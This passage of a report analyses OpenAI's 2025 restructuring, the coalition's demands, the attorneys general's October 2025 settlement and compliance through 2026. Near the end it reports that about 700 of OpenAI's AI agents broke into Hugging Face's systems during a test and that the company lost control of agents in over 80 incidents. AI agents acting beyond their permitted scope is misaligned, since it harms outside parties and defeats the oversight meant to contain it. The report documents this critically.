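Taylor wrote that the board had made its decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. In October, Jennings's office, the Delaware Department of Justice, said more directly that OpenAI had changed course after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Bonta's office said on 5 May only that it was reviewing the plan and was in "continued conversations" with the company. In his October statement, he described investigating the first plan and then the revised one, with "extensive negotiations" during that process.

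None of these statements credits Encode or the April letter. OpenAI announced the change 18 days after the coalition wrote to the attorneys general, but Jennings had opened her review six months before the letter, and Bonta's investigation was also well under way. OpenAI had other reasons to reconsider, including a judge's recent decision to let some of Musk's claims go to trial. In February the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off Musk's takeover bid, so some form of continued control was under discussion before the coalition wrote.

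The "civic leaders" may have included Encode's coalition, but ten days later OpenAI's lawyers used a similar phrase, "civic and nonprofit leaders", for the people behind the 9 April petition. The best-supported explanation is that the attorneys general pressed OpenAI to change the plan. The April letter may have helped them by setting out a detailed legal case, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

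### Why voting control falls short of management control

Semafor's *OpenAI’s for-profit plan switch isn’t enough, opponents say* (2025) reported that the coalition wrote to both offices again in mid-May. Calvin signed for Encode, alongside Hedley, Whitmer, Dorff and Vivian Dong of Whitmer's organization. They wrote that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but that OpenAI had not explained what it meant by control. They assumed OpenAI meant voting control, the power to choose a company's directors, and examined what that would give the nonprofit under Delaware's default rules.

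*Not for Private Gain* argued that the new plan would weaken the company's duty to the mission, the nonprofit's power to enforce that duty, and the ability of the attorneys general to step in.

By default, every director of a public benefit corporation (PBC), including those the nonprofit had chosen, would have a duty to balance the mission against other interests. The nonprofit could not order them to follow its own stricter duty.

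The nonprofit would also have weaker powers as a shareholder. Shareholders elect directors, can sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions such as a merger. The coalition quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff*, which states that a majority of the votes "does not in itself place a shareholder in a position of active control". With management control, by contrast, the nonprofit's board could intervene in a decision while the company was still making it.

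Enforcement would weaken as a result. The attorneys general can challenge the nonprofit's board for misusing its powers, but they cannot make it use powers it does not have. Whitmer told Obsolete that the plan would shift enforcement "from public servants in the AGs' offices to self interested shareholders". He was right about most shareholders, but the nonprofit would also be a large shareholder and could probably sue the PBC's directors. Even if it won, the directors would only have to weigh the mission properly, not put it first.

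Suppose the company has finished a new model and its safety staff want three more months to test it. Waiting would cost the company much revenue and let a competitor release first. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board could order the delay, and would have a duty to do so if the mission required it, whatever the cost. With only voting control, the nonprofit would have to leave the decision to the PBC's directors. If they weighed the mission against the lost revenue and chose to release the model, the nonprofit could replace them. But the new directors would face the same facts and owe the same duty, so they might make the same choice even if they expected to lose their seats for it.

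The coalition made a general version of this argument in a footnote, where it suggested that the law might *require* the new directors to choose profit. That is probably too strong. PBC directors have legal protection, so the nonprofit could elect cautious people who would be free to delay the model's release. But the delay would then depend on their judgment, and an attorney general could not sue them for releasing the model instead.

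Putting the same people on both boards, as Taylor expected OpenAI to do at first, would not help much, because their duty would depend on which board they were acting for.

The coalition proposed to fix the difference in duties through the PBC's certificate of incorporation. The certificate should state that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, and that every other interest ranks below these. The coalition then offered two ways to make that duty enforceable:

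- OpenAI could give the nonprofit, by contract, at least the powers it held under the old operating agreement, including the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives. These powers would need protection against later amendment or dilution.
- Alternatively, OpenAI could write another system of enforcement into the certificate, at least as independent and robust as oversight by the attorneys general.

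In April the coalition had asked the attorneys general to stop the plan and preserve all six safeguards, but now it was asking for terms on which the plan could go ahead. It still objected to losing the profit caps and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI, saying this could transfer "extraordinary future wealth and power" to investors, but it put the enforceable duty first. That priority was sensible because a company can offer investors ordinary shares and still have directors who must put the mission first. The coalition's main demand therefore no longer conflicted with OpenAI's wish for a simpler capital structure.

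### OpenAI's case for its revised plan

An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the May letter by saying that the nonprofit "would continue to have control over the PBC, full stop". In a 15 May letter to Bonta, the company's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". It would also have consent rights over significant decisions, including any change to the mission or sale of the company.

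That is much more than a shareholder is guaranteed by default. It confirmed that the nonprofit could fire the PBC's directors, which press reports had left uncertain, and it meant that the PBC could not abandon its stated mission without the nonprofit's agreement. Because the directors could be removed at any time, they had good reason to listen to the nonprofit. Whitmer welcomed the news but called it "a far cry from the direct control of the LLC the nonprofit has today".

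OpenAI's lawyers confirmed the coalition's fears about the directors' duties, writing that the PBC's directors "must balance three interests". They presented this as an advantage because it would make the company accountable to investors while the nonprofit kept it faithful to the mission. They also assured him that the PBC would be subject to the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today". That assurance is hard to reconcile with the change in duties they had described.

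They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. The comparison shows that a charity can pursue its mission through a business, but Encode and its allies had never disputed that and were defending such an arrangement.

The lawyers also rejected the California groups' claim that OpenAI planned to eliminate nonprofit control. When the groups made the claim on 9 April, it was a fair reading of OpenAI's published plan, but by 15 May it was false. In the same letter, the lawyers wrote that the groups' legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". OpenAI later pursued the same suspicion against Encode with its subpoenas. Not for Private Gain told Obsolete that none of its signatories worked for a competitor of OpenAI and that it had received no money from Musk or any competitor.

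It is unclear whether Encode contacted either attorney general again before October, but other groups did. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent in September 2025, urged them to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the for-profit company. It argued that OpenAI's combined enterprises had been operating as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. If so, the control that Encode wanted to preserve had failed well over a year before the April letter.

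## What the October 2025 settlement granted and what it did not

Neither attorney general sued. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI's nonprofit on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. Each agreed not to oppose the recapitalization in return for 20 written commitments from OpenAI, which were almost the same in both states.

Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the California Department of Justice's memorandum, so Bonta would have to hold the PBC to the commitments through the nonprofit that controls it. Disputes go to San Francisco Superior Court, and the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing. It sets no fine for a breach. Encode and the public have no evident right to enforce it.

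Bonta is also entitled to 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a reduction in its own rights. The notice gives him time to go to court, but it does not give him a veto.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings had hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. She can enforce the commitments as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries. After the deal closed, she warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

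The table compares the demands of Encode's coalition with the terms OpenAI accepted.

| Issue | What the coalition wanted | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission before profit | In every decision | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit control | Management control, or contractual powers as strong | Sole power to appoint PBC directors, shared power to remove them, approval rights over safety and some major transactions |
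| Attorney general oversight | Enforcement of the mission across the business | Oversight of how the nonprofit uses its powers, and of the 20 commitments |
| Board independence | Most directors free of personal interests in the company | An independent majority, as judged by the PBC's own board, and two nonprofit-only directors within a year |
| Governance of AGI | By the nonprofit | No special right |
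| Stop-and-assist commitment | Kept and enforceable | Still in the published Charter, but not in the PBC's certificate |
| Profit caps | Kept, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Removed, with a 26% stake and a warrant for the nonprofit |

### Mission before profit, but only on safety

In May 2025 the coalition had asked OpenAI to write the mission's priority into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI did so only for "safety and security issues", on which the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other decisions they have the ordinary PBC duty to balance the mission against those interests.

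If safety staff want three more months to test a finished model, the PBC's directors are not allowed to consider the lost revenue when deciding whether to delay its release. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also block the release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The coalition got most of what it had asked for on this kind of decision.

If OpenAI's executives wanted to lobby against a safety bill because complying would be expensive, the directors could weigh that expense against the mission, unless OpenAI treated lobbying as a safety issue. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which Calvin co-signed for Encode that November, singled out lobbying as a gap. Prices and the terms of access to AGI could fall into the same gap.

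OpenAI has not publicly explained where the boundary between the two kinds of decision lies. A September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's powers, and a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC gives it an approval right over safety matters. Neither document is public, although OpenAI had to give Bonta the contract. In September 2026 the coalition was still asking whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

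### Who controls the PBC's board

The nonprofit received the powers that OpenAI's lawyers had described to Bonta in May, including the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. It holds these powers through a special class of shares called Class N common stock. With some exceptions, the PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to issue other shares that carry votes in director elections.

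Other shareholders can remove directors too. According to the coalition, the PBC's certificate allows a two-thirds shareholder vote to dismiss a director, but shareholders cannot dismiss more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The coalition worried that investors would use this power against directors who seemed too devoted to the mission.

That would be difficult. When the deal closed, the nonprofit held 26% of the equity, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI. If every share carries one vote on removal, the nonprofit could not block a removal alone, because that takes more than a third of the votes. But reaching two-thirds without the nonprofit would have required the holders of about 90% of the other shares to agree. Without Microsoft as well, the remaining shareholders had only 47% of the votes.

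These percentages describe ownership, and voting power may differ. The certificate authorizes about 17.9 billion common and 5.5 billion preferred shares, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. If some of these shares carry no vote on removal, the nonprofit could have more or less voting power on that question than its ownership percentage.

New investment also dilutes the nonprofit's stake. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all that money bought new shares, the nonprofit's stake fell to about 22.3%, and the share of other investors needed for a removal fell from 90% to about 86%.

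Investors would not gain control of the board by voting out directors. The PBC had nine directors by September 2026, so shareholders could remove up to three in a year, and the nonprofit would choose the replacements.

A change in the PBC's bylaws may matter more. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reported, citing evidence from an expert witness for Musk, that firing the chief executive now takes two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. With eight such directors, three could block Altman's removal. The nonprofit could overcome this by replacing directors first, but the coalition had asked for a direct power to fire executives.

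The settlement's largest weakness is that almost the same people sit on the nonprofit and PBC boards. When the deal closed, every nonprofit director except Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, was also a PBC director. OpenAI defended the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The coalition replied that if these directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire them would be "effectively meaningless", because they would be supervising themselves. The attorneys general required annual training on the two sets of duties, which may help a conscientious director but does not remove the conflict.

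The nonprofit's board can also decide to give up its Class N shares, and the nonprofit would then lose most of its control over OpenAI. Encode had argued in court that no price could justify selling that control. The settlement did not rule out such a sale, although the nonprofit's directors would still owe their duty to the mission in deciding on it, and an attorney general could challenge their decision.

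### The Charter and the governance of AGI

In California, OpenAI promised that the PBC would "publish" its Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Jennings's office described a stronger commitment, to use those principles. One of the office's lawyers called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

The California wording is weak because OpenAI could publish the Charter on its website and still dispute when the stop-and-assist commitment applies. The coalition welcomed the concession as a renewed promise, but acknowledged that the commitment would have to be in the PBC's certificate to be legally binding. As of September 2026, OpenAI still had the Charter on its website and had given little indication of how it would carry out the commitment.

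The nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI and can now influence it only through its safety powers and its choice of directors. Fortune reported that Microsoft, which previously had no rights to AGI, now has access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that an independent panel verifies as AGI. The coalition called the change "a poignant loss" but conceded that nonprofit governance of AGI might be hard to reconcile with a public stock listing.

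### What the nonprofit received

At closing, the nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at $500 billion. In January 2025, the press had reported a planned stake of about $30 billion, which the coalition estimated was 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. At the October valuation, that share would have been worth roughly $45 billion to $95 billion. The nonprofit therefore got a larger share than the reported plan would have given it, but much of the increase from $30 billion came from OpenAI's higher valuation.

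The old arrangement is harder to compare because the nonprofit was entitled to all profits above the caps, in addition to equity that the press reported in 2023 as only about 2%.

The nonprofit received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price, which partly replaces this claim. The warrant pays only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, or about 16.6% a year on average. Above that threshold, its value would grow with the share price. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit could receive or the details of the old caps, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange was fair.

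The coalition feared that the warrant would reward speed. The board that profits from a tenfold rise must also decide, through its safety committee, whether to delay a profitable model. But by OpenAI's account, the payment depends on the share price when the warrant expires after fifteen years, in 2040, so reaching the target early earns nothing extra. The board would still have a financial reason to refuse a delay if it thought competitors would permanently take the market, and the 26% stake gives it a similar reason.

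### A "substantial improvement" or a bad deal

In its November statement, the coalition called the outcome "a substantial improvement over OpenAI's original restructuring proposal" but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". These judgments are consistent because the first compares the deal with the December 2024 plan and the second with the 2019 structure.

The coalition also suggested that the attorneys general might oversee OpenAI more actively than before. They had always been able to investigate the nonprofit, but now its directors had to be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year and senior PBC staff every quarter. The coalition named five indicators to watch over the next year:

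- whether directors on both boards took their separate duties seriously;
- whether the nonprofit appointed a new, independent director with relevant expertise;
- whether it appointed a qualified chief executive who was independent of the PBC;
- whether the Safety and Security Committee had staff and expert advisers;
- whether OpenAI told the public more, including the terms of the warrant and the scope of the committee's powers.

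Others were harsher. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the restructuring "impermissible" because it subordinated the nonprofit to the for-profit company. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, had wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity. Coalition member Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the overlapping boards, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Encode's allies shared that worry but emphasized the safety powers more. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the deal was meant to give the safety committee a "pretty active role," though he wanted to see who would serve on it.

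Jennings said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security", and Bonta said he had secured concessions to ensure that the nonprofit's assets served their intended purpose. Taylor argued that the business and the charity now reinforced each other, because the nonprofit's stake would be worth more as OpenAI succeeded. This is a good argument about the nonprofit's grants, but it does not address decisions in which commercial success conflicts with the mission, which were the coalition's main concern.

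### Compliance in 2026

In early September 2026, Calvin and his Encode colleague Brian McGrail co-signed a review of the 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, mostly for lack of contrary evidence. It rated three "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule on safety, the PBC's duty to supply the nonprofit with resources, and the independence of the PBC's board. It found partial compliance on protecting teenagers and others, and uncertain compliance on governance policies and committees. The remaining two were not yet due.

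**Safety decisions.** The best evidence that the new powers work is Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial in May. He said the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for information had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback.

Two months later, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". They resumed testing on 7 July, three days after agents crashed an internal server. The coalition argued that the attack was foreseeable and questioned whether OpenAI had considered only the mission.

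The evidence shows serious failures of supervision, but not that any director put profit ahead of safety. It also shows a practical limit of the settlement, because the committee's clearest power is to stop a release and these models caused damage before release. The committee also oversees model development, so it could probably have intervened, but only if someone had told it about the problem. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did, but has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

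**The second director.** On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. OpenAI met the October deadline by appointing an outside expert, though it could have moved an existing director off the PBC's board instead. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from a year after the deal, called the appointment the "bare minimum" because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still served on both boards.

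In its September review, the coalition found no public evidence that the safety committee had its own staff, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. Taylor had testified in May that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description fits poorly with the safety committee's power to overrule the PBC. Under the memorandum, the PBC must provide the resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree, so the board can get the committee more staff if it needs them.

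The PBC must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The first report was due around the end of October, and OpenAI had not published one by early September. The coalition asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what counts as a safety decision, when the committee had intervened and how the stop-and-assist commitment would work.

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. As of September, the coalition knew of no amendment to the PBC's certificate, but it wanted OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would remain in force after it listed its shares. The Economic Security Project reported that Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a member of EyesOnOpenAI, went further and urged Bonta to revisit the memorandum.

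On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases the case on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on a breach of the memorandum or on charity law. One practical advantage is that a nuisance claim depends on the danger to the public, whereas proving a breach of the mission-only rule would require evidence of what the PBC's directors had considered. Bonta can also seek $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

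The allegations still bear on the settlement. Bonta's office blamed the attack on a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", which is what the mission-only rule was supposed to prevent. It also accused OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of more than 80 incidents in which the company had lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI had promised the office "timely information about its operations" in the memorandum. Bonta can still enforce that promise separately, since the memorandum preserves both parties' rights in other litigation.
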